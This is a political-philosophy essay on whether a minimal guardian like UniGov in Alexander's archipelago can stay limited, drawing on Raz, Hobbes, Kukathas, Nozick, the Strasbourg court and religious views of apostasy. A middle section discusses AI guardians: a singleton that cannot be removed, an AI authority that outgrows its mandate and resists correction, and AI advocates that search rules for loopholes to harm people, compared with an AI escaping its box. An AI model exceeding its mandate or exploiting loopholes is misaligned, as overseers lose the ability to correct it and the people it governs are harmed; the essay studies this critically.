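Wide support for a prohibition doesn't make it neutral. A guardian's defender might argue that it does, and *The Limits of Law* reports a form of this argument from Brian Barry, who said that harm is bad from the point of view of "a very wide range of conceptions of the good". That is true of death, disease and broken bones, and it is an excellent reason to put them first on the list of prohibited harms. But suppose that 999 colonies out of a thousand condemn killing a daughter who has dishonoured her family, and one regards it as a painful duty. In that colony, the ban overrules a sincere view of what a family must do.

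Agreement also changes over time. In 1700, most European governments flogged criminals and many profited from slavery, so a guardian that banned only what everybody condemned would have permitted both. People who now want flogging on the list rely on the belief that it is wrong, and they would have been right to say so in 1700, when few rulers agreed.

But a value can be non-neutral without being distinctively liberal. To forbid the flogging, a guardian must hold that a town may not do this to a person for what she says about God. Many people who distrust autonomy agree, including believers who would never encourage a daughter to question her faith. To call shunning or withheld schooling a harm, however, a guardian usually has to say how many choices a person needs, or how much she should know about other ways to live, and the case for the harm floor then starts to resemble the case for autonomy.

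## When do limited guarantees become general rule?

A guardian whose harm floor rests on liberal values might still govern very little, and one whose floor every religion accepts might use it to run the islands. To find out which kind of guardian UniGov is, one has to ask what it may do and who can stop it:

1. Which subjects may it make rules about, and does the list end anywhere?
2. Does it outrank every other authority on those subjects?
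3. Who decides whether it has gone beyond its list?
4. How far may its officials look into homes, schools and accounts?
5. Can the people it governs change its mandate or end it?

Whether the guardian has general rule depends mostly on how long the list of guarantees is and who interprets it. The other answers show how closely the guardian governs and whether anyone can remove it.

By this test, an ordinary state at least claims general rule. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz held that the officials of almost every legal system claim authority to regulate any behaviour, and authority over every other organisation their subjects belong to, including churches and chess clubs. On his account, a government that has never passed a law about chess still claims that it could, and permitting chess is one way of regulating it. *Razian Authority and Law* (Specyal, 2012) notes that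 the only exceptions Raz could think of were international legal systems.

When a guardian doesn't forbid a practice, it matters whether it is giving permission or has no authority over the matter. Suppose a visitor asks UniGov's ambassador why Christiantopia may ban dancing. If he answers that UniGov allows the ban, he is talking like an official of an ordinary state. UniGov's authority is limited if he answers instead that dancing is none of its business, and couldn't become so unless the islands changed its mandate.

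Raz thought that an authority must claim power over everything to claim supremacy. Specyal disagrees, pointing out that parents outrank babysitters and teachers without claiming to regulate everything their children do. Raz also believed that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Specyal argues that officials who accepted this could not sincerely claim authority over everything. If Specyal is right, a guardian can coherently be supreme on a few subjects and have no say on the rest.

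Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to expect authority over a few subjects to extend to more. In the second part of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Common-Wealth*, people agree to authorise everything that a ruler or assembly does and decides, so that they can live in peace. Those who voted against the ruler are bound as firmly as those who voted for him, and none of them may change the form of government afterwards. The purpose is narrow, but Hobbes thought that whoever is responsible for peace must also judge what threatens it. In a later chapter, *Of Power Ecclesiastical*, he applied this to teaching. He argued that people act on their opinions and will disobey if they think obedience will hurt them more than disobedience, so the sovereign must decide which doctrines are fit to teach, including in sermons.

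The same reasoning applies to exit. People stay or leave because of what they believe, so a guardian responsible for free exit has a reason to judge what they hear about leaving. Hobbes's sovereign needn't interfere much either. Hobbes wrote that subjects are free wherever the sovereign has made no rule, and he expected the law to let them choose their diet, their trade and how they raise their children. But the sovereign could withdraw those freedoms at any time.

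Hobbes is less convincing when he says that one ruler must judge, without appeal, what peace requires. A fire inspector decides whether a staircase is dangerous, and the owner can challenge that decision in court. Hobbes would say that the court is then the real sovereign. The court does make the final decision about staircases, but it doesn't command the firemen, and it needn't have final authority over anything else.

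### What UniGov may do

Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that UniGov "does very very little". He says that, with exceptions for children and for evening out taxes, it just prevents communities from using force on one another. In his story, it does rather more than that. The table scores each power on how many subjects it reaches and how much scrutiny it would require from officials. Alexander describes most of the powers in a sentence or two, so the scores are inferences.

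| Power | Range of subjects | Depth of inspection | Term somebody must define |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an army against invaders | Narrow | Shallow: ships and troops | Invasion |
| Stopping damage that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions | Wide | Moderate: factories, farms and power stations | Damage |
| Keeping unwanted broadcasts and goods out of a community | Moderate | Moderate: signals and cargo | Contact |
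| Protecting people who want to leave | Wide | Deep: quarrels within families | Coercion |
| Enforcing laws on child-rearing | Wide | Deep: homes | Abuse |
| Teaching every child one class | Narrow | Shallow: a register of children | A "non-brainwashed" view |
| Collecting taxes, with extra from people who leave a high-tax colony once they have had the benefits | Moderate | Deep: incomes and motives | Malicious departure |

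The tax is an odd power for UniGov to have, since its job is to protect people's right to leave. Alexander worries about parents who move to a colony with excellent, expensive schools and move away once their children have grown up, so UniGov has them keep paying higher taxes in their new homes. He sees that this might make a lesbian separatist subsidise the Christiantopia that oppressed her, and suggests that the extra money could go to UniGov instead. Either way, UniGov charges some people for leaving and has to decide who left for bad reasons.

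UniGov outranks the colonies, since it has the only army allowed to enter one. Alexander mentions no court that could order it to stop, and the way he builds it illustrates Hobbes's argument well. The wizard doesn't want to rule. He bans war, then notices pollution, then unwanted broadcasts, then children, then tax avoidance, and gives UniGov a new power each time. Later in the essay, Alexander considers colonies that separate by race and sees that some would start out poorer, so he adds taxes that move money from rich communities to poor ones. Each addition addresses a real problem, and nothing in the story would prevent the next one.

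It is unclear whether the islanders can revise all this. Communities "donate" to the army, which suggests that they joined willingly, and Alexander imagines both Christians and capitalists as very patriotic about the archipelago. But he gives them no vote on UniGov's powers and no procedure for leaving it, so they may support a government that they cannot change.

"Very very little" might fairly describe UniGov's presence on an ordinary day, since most islanders would seldom meet an official. But UniGov may act against anyone who uses "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep a person in the colony, which could include a great many parents. As written, UniGov comes close to general rule, mainly because nobody else interprets its mandate. The islands could change that with a charter and an independent court, while letting UniGov keep its army, its embassies and even its class.

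### From one guarantee to many rules

Suppose a young man tells the embassy that if he leaves, his uncle will call in a loan he made to the young man's father. UniGov has to see the uncle's accounts to find out whether the loan exists and is overdue. Then it has to decide whether demanding repayment of a real debt can count as coercion. If it can, every lender in Christiantopia needs to know when he may collect a debt, and UniGov has written a rule of banking law. The next year, a farmer leaves his land in trust for whichever of his children marry in the church, and UniGov must decide whether that is coercion too. If it says yes, it has also made a rule about wills.

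None of the officials in this story wants more power, but they have a guarantee to enforce and people keep bringing them hard cases. A narrower guarantee would produce fewer hard cases. If UniGov only punished people for locking others in or beating them, it could dismiss both complaints without examining anyone's accounts.

Kukathas thinks enforcement leads to a single final authority. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (Kukathas, 2009) imagines a Union of Liberty, in which everyone must have every liberty she has not expressly given up. If communities could interpret liberty for themselves, some would call their members free and carry on as before. So the Union needs one official meaning of liberty, a central court to apply it, and a law setting out which laws every community must have. Kukathas considers this an orthodoxy, even though it is libertarian. He suggests that the Hutterites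 might not be able to operate there, partly because they don't tell their members that they have a right to reject membership. He also expects the strongest groups to capture the court.

This is a strong argument against a general guardian of liberty, which would have to examine property, speech, work and worship. A guardian of exit needs an official definition only of "exit", but Kukathas makes a version of the argument against it too. In *E pluribus plurum* (2012), he criticises Nozick's claim that a minimal state could be a mere framework for other people's utopias. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* sets out Kukathas's reasons. A state that protects the right to leave must decide how easy leaving should be. It must also collect taxes, which could destroy a community that produces little surplus. Kukathas concludes that the state "will never be merely a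 framework" and will offer its own way of life, backed by force.

Friedman, who wrote the post, finds this puzzling because he thinks Kukathas is complaining about actual states when he should be discussing an ideal one with a limited charter. Nozick wanted to show that a minimal state could arise through steps that violate nobody's rights, and he didn't say that any real state had arisen that way or stayed minimal. That is a fair defence of Nozick, but it doesn't answer the point about exit, because even an ideal state's officials will have to decide what "exit" means in its charter the first time somebody disputes it.

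### The judges in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights shows that an authority can have the last word on important matters without governing everything else. The Court applies a short treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, to 46 countries, and almost anyone who has lost in their own country's courts can complain to it. If a government says that a case falls outside the Court's powers, the Court decides that too. It therefore has much the same say over its own limits as UniGov, but France and Norway still make their own laws on nearly everything and don't much resemble each other.

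One reason is the *margin of appreciation*, the latitude the Strasbourg judges give a country in deciding what a right requires there. An important early case, *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), concerned *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a section on sex. An English court had convicted the publisher of an obscenity offence and ordered his copies destroyed, although the book was on sale in several other European countries. The Strasbourg judges found no violation of free speech. They said that Europe had no uniform idea of morals, and that a country's own authorities were generally better placed to judge what its morals required.

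In *Lautsi v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights let Italy keep crucifixes on the walls of its state schools, overturning a unanimous ruling by a smaller panel of its judges. A year earlier, in *A, B and C v. Ireland*, it had accepted Ireland's ban on abortions sought for reasons of health or well-being, although most European countries allowed them. It still ruled for one of the three women who brought the case, because Irish law allowed an abortion if a woman's life was at risk but gave her no workable way to find out whether she qualified.

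States have much less latitude on intimate matters. In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the Court ruled against a law in Northern Ireland that made sex between men a crime, although the government pointed to strong religious feeling there. A court that followed these rulings would let Christiantopia hang a crucifix in its school but would probably end its ban on sexual deviance. The latitude can also shrink when other countries change, as it did for judicial birching on the Isle of Man.

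The Court's short list has grown, as Hobbes's argument implies it would. The Convention protects a right to private and family life but doesn't mention the environment. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), the judges applied that right to fumes from a waste-treatment plant a few yards from a family's home. In 2024 the Court ruled that Switzerland had violated it by doing too little about climate change. It is hard to say which subjects the right could never cover. But the Court rules only on complaints brought to it, and it let Switzerland choose how to cut its emissions.

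The Court also has no police and no inspectors who patrol Europe. In 2005 it ruled against Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners. The House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 in 2011 to keep the ban, and the government waited until 2017 to offer a minor change that affected few prisoners, which the other European governments accepted. A prisoner who wanted to vote could reasonably think the Court too weak, but nobody in London had to fear that it would use force against the city.

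Governments can revise the system too. Member states agreed to add a reference to the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble, and the change took effect in 2021. A country can also leave on six months' notice. Greece's military rulers announced in 1969 that they would do so, while other governments were examining their use of torture.

That last rule would be a disaster for the archipelago. If Christiantopia could withdraw from UniGov on six months' notice, the elders could give notice as soon as a girl started asking about the embassy. Individuals have a secure way out only if their colony can't end the guarantee on its own. The islands could still control UniGov together, for instance by letting three-quarters of them amend its charter, though Christiantopia might then be in the minority for a long time.

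The comparison is also weak because Strasbourg can remain remote only while national judges apply the Convention first and settle most complaints. Christiantopia may be an absolute monarchy with no court that would rule against the elders. UniGov's officials would have to find the facts themselves, often from witnesses who are afraid to speak, so they would need to look more closely than the Strasbourg judges do. The Court shows that final authority over a few rights is compatible with wide variety, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when most of the communities reject those rights.

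### A guardian that misses nothing

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine.

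Bostrom thinks such a machine might be almost undetectable in daily life and act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few conditions such as security. He warns against assuming that every singleton would tend to expand as large bureaucracies do. A singleton could therefore be supreme everywhere without exercising general rule, using its power only to keep the embassy doors open. But by definition it would be able to control far more, and the islanders would depend on its continued restraint.

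Better enforcement can make the same written rule much more intrusive. UniGov's ban on the slightest coercion is tolerable partly because human officials would miss most of it. They would rarely hear a mother tell her son in her own kitchen that he'll break her heart if he goes. A machine with a microphone in every kitchen would hear this every time, in every family, and would have to classify it as coercion or as love. The machine might find the one father in a thousand who had locked a door without officers having to search the other 999 homes. It could then delete the rest of its recordings, but it would still have listened to every family.

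An AI guardian might also be permanent. Bostrom says a singleton could be perpetually stable if surveillance and other technologies prevented challengers from emerging. When an ordinary country goes wrong, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and the neighbours' success may inspire reform. None of that happens to a bad singleton, because there is nobody outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies as a precaution. The archipelago already has that variety, but every island would be under the same guardian, so no island could show the others what life was like without it.

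The islanders may also be unable to follow the guardian's reasoning. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rost examines an AI authority whose formal powers look quite modest. A constitution confines it to a particular job, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Lower governments keep all their other powers, and humans can suspend or dissolve the authority and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it is at least trying to do its job. It still fails four of Rost's six tests for structural reasons. It lacks legitimacy, dominates the people it serves, tends to outgrow its limits, and leaves everyone exposed if it breaks down. Rost thinks that whether it can pass the other two tests, accountability and whether people can correct it or shut it down, may depend on technical progress.

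Rost describes three ways the authority's scope could grow. Legislatures may see it do its first job well and lawfully give it another, and then another. In an emergency it may exceed its mandate, and people may approve afterwards because the action worked. The boundary of its job may also be so vague that the authority can connect almost anything to it. Rost's remedies are, respectively, a rigid constitution, emergency rules written in advance, and independent judges of the boundary.

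Such checks can be weak. Under European Union law, national parliaments can object that a proposal takes over something they could handle themselves, and if enough of them object, the European Commission must review it. In 2012 twelve parliaments triggered this procedure for the first time, over a proposed law on the right to strike. The Commission did not accept their objection and could have gone ahead, but it withdrew the proposal, citing a lack of political support. An island that wants to keep UniGov out of its wills and loans would therefore need a court whose decisions bind UniGov.

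Rost thinks careful design might solve the problem of growth, but is more pessimistic about domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By that standard, a vastly superior AI would dominate the islanders even if it only ever issued tickets, because they couldn't stop it from doing more. Giving it fewer duties wouldn't change that. Rost concludes that political theory doesn't yet have an answer, because it has always assumed that rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds.

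Ordinary accountability rests on the same assumption. Legislators may not understand everything a central bank does, but they can see whether it met its inflation target, question its governor, and replace the governor even if the bank is secretive. Rost argues that with a far more capable AI, these separate checks would weaken together, since each depends on overseers being able to judge the AI's work.

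That is persuasive for an AI with a complicated job, but a minimal guardian might have a simple one. Anyone can check whether the daughter boarded the ship, or whether a man has fresh marks from a whip. Rost similarly suggests confining such an AI to areas where people can judge the results. The islanders would have much more trouble checking a ruling that a woman had never been able to judge her own upbringing, or that a village's contentment was the product of manipulation. The stricter the guardian's exit requirements, the more its rulings concern what is going on in people's minds, and the more the islanders have to take on trust.

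Rost anticipates the objection that these tests come from democratic theory, so an unelected superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for courts, central banks and the European Union, so not everything fails them. This shows that the tests can tell institutions apart, but not that Christiantopia's elders should accept them, since the elders already obey a God whose reasons they don't expect to understand.

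### Can a fixed list protect people?

If the islanders can't trust the guardian's judgment, they could remove the need for it by writing down exactly what the guardian must prevent and having it enforce only those words. Commenters on the ELYSIUM proposal, in which an AI advocate builds each person a private utopia, argued about whether that would work.

Thomas Cederborg was willing to assume that the proposal's rules were perfectly enforced. Cederborg's objection is that some people want others to suffer. A believer may wish no one any harm and still hold that an ethical AI has to punish heretics. The believer's advocate would then have a reason to hurt a particular heretic, whose only protection would be rules written by people much less clever than the advocate. It would look for a way to hurt the heretic that the rules permit, and if the writers closed that gap, it would look for another.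 Cederborg compares this with building an AI that will try to escape and then trying to find every hole in its box.

Roko replied that this would be a problem only if the advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that police them. But even very powerful police would have no grounds to stop an act that breaks no rule, so Cederborg has the stronger argument here. Roko then suggested that AIs could help people negotiate better rules, and that a person could block other people's advocates from knowing about him. Another idea was to let anyone halt something in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. Cederborg pointed out that ten people with modest needs could together destroy nine others this way without losing anything they cared about. Roko admitted having no fully satisfactory answer to people who demand rights over what happens in one another's utopias.

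Cederborg suggests worrying less about what powerful AIs may do and more about what they want. Each person would have some influence over which wishes about her an AI could adopt. Roko thought this would cause more conflict. Supervising the aims of every advocate would also be a much bigger job for a guardian than enforcing a list.

This part of the exchange applies less to colonies that humans run. The elders of Christiantopia may find a loophole in UniGov's rules, but they aren't vastly cleverer than the people who wrote the rules, and a legislature can close one loophole faster than the elders can find ten more. A fixed list of forbidden harms is most dangerous when a far more intelligent opponent is searching it for gaps. The obvious remedy then is to let the guardian forbid unlisted harms, but this means its power is no longer limited to a fixed set of subjects.

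People had similar hopes for software before anyone proposed private utopias. In *No Mods, No Masters*, Sobel and Grimmelmann describe cyberlibertarians who wanted to free online communities from human moderators by putting the rules into unalterable code. They call this "a mirage". An unalterable rule keeps moderators from abusing their discretion, but the people who wrote it had to use discretion too, and nobody can correct their choices when a case comes up that they didn't foresee.

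### No ruler at the top

Kukathas would rather have no guardian with final authority. His alternative to the Union is a Federation of Liberty, in which communities may not attack one another and nobody may use force to change how another community treats its members. No one has to send a runaway back. Outsiders may broadcast into a closed community, but its leaders may jam the signal. A captive may appoint someone to rescue her, but would-be rescuers have no right to inspect the community to find out whether anyone wants rescuing.

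He accepts that, as a result, even slavery could have a lawful place in the Federation. He defends the Federation anyway, because he thinks that no power should be a final court of appeal from which nobody can dissent. Creating a greater power to stop abuses does not guarantee that it will stop them. He notes that the United States Constitution, the most libertarian the world has known, was written as if slavery were consistent with freedom for all.

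No one in the Federation rules all the islands, but the daughter may still live under general rule. Christiantopia's council may legislate on her clothes, work and prayers, decide the limits of its own power, and search her room, and no one may come in to stop it. Her right to leave protects her only once she is outside. One reply is that a hundred petty tyrants are less dangerous than one large one, because people who escape from a petty tyrant have somewhere to go. This is a serious reply, and Canada's residential schools are evidence for it, but the arrangement makes everyone else safer by leaving the people who can't escape unprotected.

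Kukathas says that there is no third possibility. In *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'*, Lester denies that enforcing liberty requires a monopoly on law and accuses Kukathas of overlooking the arguments for anarchy. Perhaps rival protection agencies could enforce the right to leave. But they would still need permission to enter Christiantopia, and a girl without money or a telephone would struggle to hire one.

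The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar proposes that communities share authority with the state instead of losing it. She objects to relying on exit because it makes a woman choose between accepting all her community's rules and leaving "her whole world behind", a phrase that *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* quotes. In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), she divides each area of law into parts and gives neither the state nor the community control over all of them. In family law, for example, a religious community might decide whom it recognizes as married, while the state decides who gets the house. If the community fails to give a member a remedy on a question it controls, she may take that question to the state at a point settled in advance and remain a member.

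In Christiantopia, the elders could keep control of weddings and church membership, while UniGov dealt with property and children when a marriage ended. A wife whose elders refused to release her from a violent husband could go to UniGov after, say, six months. Knowing this, the elders would have a reason to treat her better from the start. Shachar hopes groups will reform themselves to avoid losing such cases.

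Her scheme reaches into more areas of life than a bare exit right, since UniGov would now rule on houses and custody. Kukathas would call this an obvious expansion. But UniGov would share those subjects with the elders, so neither could govern the whole of a woman's marriage. The scheme improves on UniGov mainly by limiting supremacy, but it doesn't settle who has the last word. If a divorced couple disagree about whether their son should go to the church school, the elders will say this concerns membership and UniGov will say it concerns custody. If UniGov decides who is right, it is setting its own limits again. An independent court would have to decide, preferably one with no army or embassies of its own, so that its judges gained nothing by widening UniGov's share.

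The choice of judges would then matter a lot. In *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, Spinner-Halev (2001) complains that feminist critics of group power treat the state as an "abstract, benign actor". He thinks Israel ought to reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over Jewish marriages, but he argues that it is different for a mostly Jewish legislature to rewrite the family law of a Muslim minority that has suffered discrimination. He would usually let an oppressed group keep or reform its own rules, even where they are unfair to women, while the state does more to help women throughout society. If Christiantopia's founders had sailed to the archipelago to escape persecution, and their persecutors' grandchildren now sat on the court, the elders would have good reason to distrust a ruling about their school, even if the same ruling would have been fair coming from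 other judges.

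## Could illiberal communities accept the guarantees for their own reasons?

Even a guardian with a short charter and fair judges would owe Christiantopia's elders a reason to accept it. Most of the reasons offered so far come from liberals, and the elders aren't liberals. Nozick thought his argument would work for almost everybody because it starts from what each person would regard as the best possible world.

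### A world that nobody wants to leave

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can create any world, including its people, by imagining it, and those people can do the same. Anyone who can think of a better world may move there, and its inhabitants may also leave. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an *association*, and a world that some people may not leave an *east-berlin*. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another association that they would rather join and that they believe would last.

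An association is unstable if any group of its members would each do better by leaving together to form their own. If you make yourself absolute monarch over a thousand subjects who work for your benefit, they can imagine the same world without you, and they will all move there. Associations also compete for members as firms compete for workers, so each person can expect to receive about what her presence is worth to the others, unless everyone there prefers another rule, such as equal shares.

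Nozick forbids creating people in a way that you know will make them want to stay, including by giving them a past that you know will produce that wish. So you couldn't cheat by creating a thousand people whose greatest wish is to be your slaves, and who would never leave because they couldn't imagine anything better.

Nozick expects three kinds of utopian to react differently to a framework that lets people found, join and leave communities. *Existential* utopians want a certain kind of community to exist for those who like it. Alexander's dieters are an example, provided they don't mind what people eat on other islands. *Missionary* utopians want everyone to live in one way, but will use only persuasion. Both of these kinds can support the framework. *Imperialistic* utopians would force everyone to live in one way, so they will oppose the framework for as long as anyone disagrees with them,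 and Nozick replies to them that "you can't satisfy everybody".

Nozick doesn't explain why the imperialists should be the ones to go unsatisfied. If the reason is that forcing people is wrong, his argument depends on the moral case for liberty, which he wanted to do without in this part of his book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* suggests that he could appeal instead to people's ignorance about which communities suit them best, which gives even imperialists a reason to allow experiments. That might persuade someone who is unsure how people should live, but the elders believe that God has already told them. The entry also considers the objection that a contest allowing conquest would teach people even more, since it would show which communities can defend themselves.

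### Only wishes about one's own community

In *The framework for utopia*, Bader looks for a way to exclude the imperialists without relying on morality or ignorance. He takes utopia to mean a world that is best for each person by that person's own standards. Such a world is possible only if everyone's wishes, whatever they are, can come true together.

Many wishes conflict. The elders may wish that no island were atheist, while the atheists wish to keep theirs. One person may want UniGov to keep order across the archipelago, and another may want a single church to do it. But if each person's wishes concern only her own community, and there are enough communities, all of those wishes can be satisfied. So Bader counts only these wishes. He concludes that the minimal state is the most extensive one that could, in principle, let all of them come true, because any larger state would forbid some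 kind of community that somebody might want. Imperialists can still run their own island as they please, as long as they don't invade another.

Fowler's *Stability and Utopia* (1980) objects that the communities see the minimal state as "forcing its ideals on them". Bader quotes this and largely accepts it, because people can choose their community but not the framework around it, and every framework imposes on those who would prefer a different one. He defends the minimal state by arguing that its ideals, unlike those of other frameworks, are compatible with every wish of the kind that counts.

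That is a large concession, because the elders may care more about the order of the whole archipelago than about anything in their own town, especially if they think a godless capital will tempt their grandchildren. Bader's test also excludes generous wishes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. An abolitionist's wish that nobody anywhere be enslaved wouldn't count either, even if it was their deepest wish. Bader can exclude these wishes without thinking them worthless, because no framework could satisfy all of them. But a framework that leaves out what people care about most doesn't suit everyone in the way Nozick's readers may have hoped.

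Some communities would also struggle to survive even though their members' wishes count. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, repeats a question from the philosopher Peter Singer about a community that shares its wealth. Its richest members can leave with their money, and poor people from harsher communities will want to join. Wolff thinks the community could not last long without restricting how much property people take with them, and he expects the framework to drift towards capitalism without a welfare state. Cordasco adds that founding a community resembles providing a public good, so a state that does nothing to coordinate founders may end up with a narrower range of communities than people want. Both points are compatible with Bader's claim, which is about what is possible in principle. But a Hutterite colony that had to pay everyone who left could reasonably say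 that the framework suits some communities much better than others.

### Parents who want the town to last

The daughter's parents don't mind how the atheists live, and they would never force anyone on another island to convert. They sailed to Christiantopia because they wanted a congregation that would last through their children. In Nozick's terms they are existential utopians, who should support the framework wholeheartedly. But if the daughter is their only child and wants to leave, whether the framework can give them what they want depends on exactly what they want.

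| What the parents want | Can they have it if she leaves? |
|---|---|
| To spend their own lives among believers | Yes, if enough neighbours stay |
| The congregation to continue after their deaths | Yes, if converts or other people's children keep it going |
| Their own descendants to carry it on | No |

The first wish is about their own community. So is the second, although they won't be alive to see it come true. In Nozick's fantasy they could always imagine willing newcomers, but real converts are scarce, as the Amish have found, so in practice the second wish depends heavily on children. The third wish can come true only if this particular young woman lives where her parents want her to.

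On one reading, that third wish is about the parents' own community, since it concerns who belongs to it. In that case it counts, and it conflicts with the daughter's wish to live somewhere else. Bader's claim that all the wishes that count can be satisfied together is then false, and the framework isn't neutral between parent and child, because the child's wish always prevails.

Alternatively, the parents' wish might be about their daughter's life. The framework then excludes it, as it did the conqueror's wish, and stays neutral among the wishes that remain. But the parents could reply that this result depends entirely on the classification, which treats their daughter's membership as her own affair and them as outsiders to it. They believe that a child's place in the congregation is as much a part of her parents' lives as of hers.

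Wishes about other people can't all come true together, but this doesn't quite show that Bader had no choice. Suppose that each family counted as one party, with the parents speaking for it and nobody asking what grown children wanted. Each family could then live in the community it preferred, and no family's wish about its own home would need to conflict with another's. This framework for families also satisfies a complete set of wishes. To reject it, Bader has to rely on his starting point, that utopia must be best for each *person*, and say that the daughter is one of the persons.

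That starting point is a substantive claim about who counts, and it has to come from outside the test. It is still a modest claim, since it doesn't imply that a chosen life is better than an inherited one. A Christian who expects God to judge each soul separately can easily accept it, but an elder who thinks a household answers to God through its head probably can't. To him, the framework is biased before anyone considers any wishes.

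The parents may be able to avoid the conflict by raising a daughter who never wants to leave. Bader admits that his argument doesn't rule this out. It depends only on whether people would rather be in another community, so a town passes even if someone has brainwashed all its members into contentment. It also passes if the elders have killed everyone who was dissatisfied, because only living members' preferences count. A guardian therefore can't use this argument to justify a harm floor and would need a separate argument for it.

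Applied to parents, Nozick's rule against creating contented slaves would forbid them to raise children in a way that they know will make the children want to stay. Amish parents know that most children raised their way join the church. Parents don't design their children as completely as Nozick's imaginary creators do, but a guardian that took the rule seriously would have to inspect how every child came to love home. If the guardian ignored the rule, the parents could have most of what they wanted, and the children's contentment would prove little.

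Nozick never applied the rule to real families or settled what children must learn, but he was clear about adults. He would let a man sell himself into slavery, and he thought a whole generation could sign away the framework's freedoms for itself. He also held that a person may choose some things for himself that "no one may choose for another", so the framework would apply again when the next generation came of age. Illiberal parents might accept all of this for themselves, but they disagree with Nozick about their children.

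### Reasons from inside a faith

Elders who reject Bader's starting point may still have reasons of their own to let people leave. John Locke tried to find such reasons for the Christians of seventeenth-century Europe, many of whom thought God approved of religious coercion. Goldie explains in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that their preachers relied on St Augustine's reading of a verse in Luke's Gospel, "compel them to come in", and taught that a Christian ruler had a duty to suppress error.

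Locke, in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), answered them as a fellow Christian. He called toleration the chief mark of the true Church, and regarded boasts about ancient titles and grand worship as signs that people wanted power over one another. He argued that laws need penalties, which are useless here because they can't convince a mind. The *Letter* also defines a church as a voluntary society. Locke held that nobody is born a member of one, because he thought it absurd that people would inherit religion as they inherit land. If Christiantopia's elders agree, they can't claim the daughter merely because of who her parents are.

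Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 that force can work indirectly. It can't make anyone believe, but it can make people attend to arguments they would otherwise ignore. The elders could say the same about a locked gate, which keeps the daughter where she will go on hearing sermons. Proast's reply weakens Locke's claim that penalties can't change what people believe, though Locke had other arguments against him, including that rulers are no better than anyone else at picking the true religion. Locke also refused to tolerate atheists, because he thought that promises and oaths don't bind someone who denies God. A town that took its rules from the *Letter* would have clear reasons to let a Baptist go but would need a further reason to protect the daughter.

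Anabaptists have a more secure reason to accept a right of exit, because it is part of their idea of a church. In the 1520s they rejected infant baptism on the ground that a person must repent and believe first. The Schleitheim Confession, which a group of them adopted in 1527, leaves the sword to worldly rulers and limits the church's punishment to the ban, or exclusion. Such a church would not consider a baptised adult who stayed only because they could not leave to be a true member. Anabaptists can also accept much of a harm floor, at least for adults, since their discipline is not physical.

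Not every Anabaptist followed the principle. In 1534 a radical group took over the German city of Münster and drove out residents who refused adult baptism. The principle also supports less than a guardian might want. Amish parents believe that baptism must be a free choice, but they still went to court to keep their teenagers out of high school. Since most Anabaptists reject violence, they could agree that the gate must stay open but still condemn UniGov for threatening to burn any city that shuts it.

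Muslims have argued for centuries about whether a person may leave Islam. The Qur'an says that there is no compulsion in religion, while a saying attributed to Muhammad orders death for anyone who changes his religion. Most classical jurists accepted the death penalty for a sane adult man who left Islam and refused to return. They reconciled this with the verse in various ways, such as reading it as a rule against forcing outsiders to convert. Jurists of the Hanafi school exempted women from execution but prescribed prison until they repented, so women were still not free to leave.

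Many modern scholars disagree with the classical jurists. In *Freedom of Religion, Apostasy and Islam* (2004), Abdullah Saeed and Hassan Saeed argue that the death penalty for apostasy conflicts with the Qur'an and that the early Muslims were dealing with something closer to treason. Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-born legal scholar, argues in *Islam and the Secular State* (2008) that a person can be a Muslim only by conviction and free choice, so Muslims themselves need a state that doesn't enforce religion. Another verse of the Qur'an rebukes people who stayed under oppression when God's earth was wide enough for them to emigrate. This is a good Islamic reason for letting people move, but the verse concerns believers who leave to practise their faith and would not obviously cover someone who leaves to give it up.

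MacIntyre would need examples of traditions that approve of captivity on reflection, and the Hanafi jurists provide one, since their work was carefully reasoned. But the modern scholars use the same scripture to reach the opposite conclusion, so the tradition also contains grounds for an exit right. UniGov should not tell a Muslim colony which reading is correct. It can let the colony's own scholars argue for an exit right, while protecting anyone who leaves in the meantime.

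In *The Liberal Conscience* (2006), the political theorist Lucas Swaine argues that theocrats of any faith are already committed to the principles that a person's conscience must be free to reject mistaken religious doctrines, to accept the good, and to tell good doctrines from bad ones. Theocrats want people in other communities to give up false gods and embrace the true one, which those people can't do if their own elders prevent them from considering it. Swaine therefore thinks theocrats have reasons, by their own standards, to accept freedom of conscience. In return, he would let theocratic communities inside a liberal state govern many of their own affairs, subject to minimum standards that include a right to leave.

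This should appeal to missionaries. If Christiantopia hopes to win converts from the atheists, it needs those converts to be able to leave, and UniGov is unlikely to guarantee exit from the atheists' colony without also guaranteeing it from Christiantopia. A colony that doesn't want converts has no such interest. The elders could also accept the first two principles but deny that the third still applies to the daughter. They may say that a conscience needs freedom to look for the truth, but that she had already been given the truth and now wants freedom to lose it. Swaine can reasonably reply that she can't know it is the truth unless she is free to examine it. But to accept that reply, the elders would have to value her own judgement of their doctrine, which is close to what they disputed.

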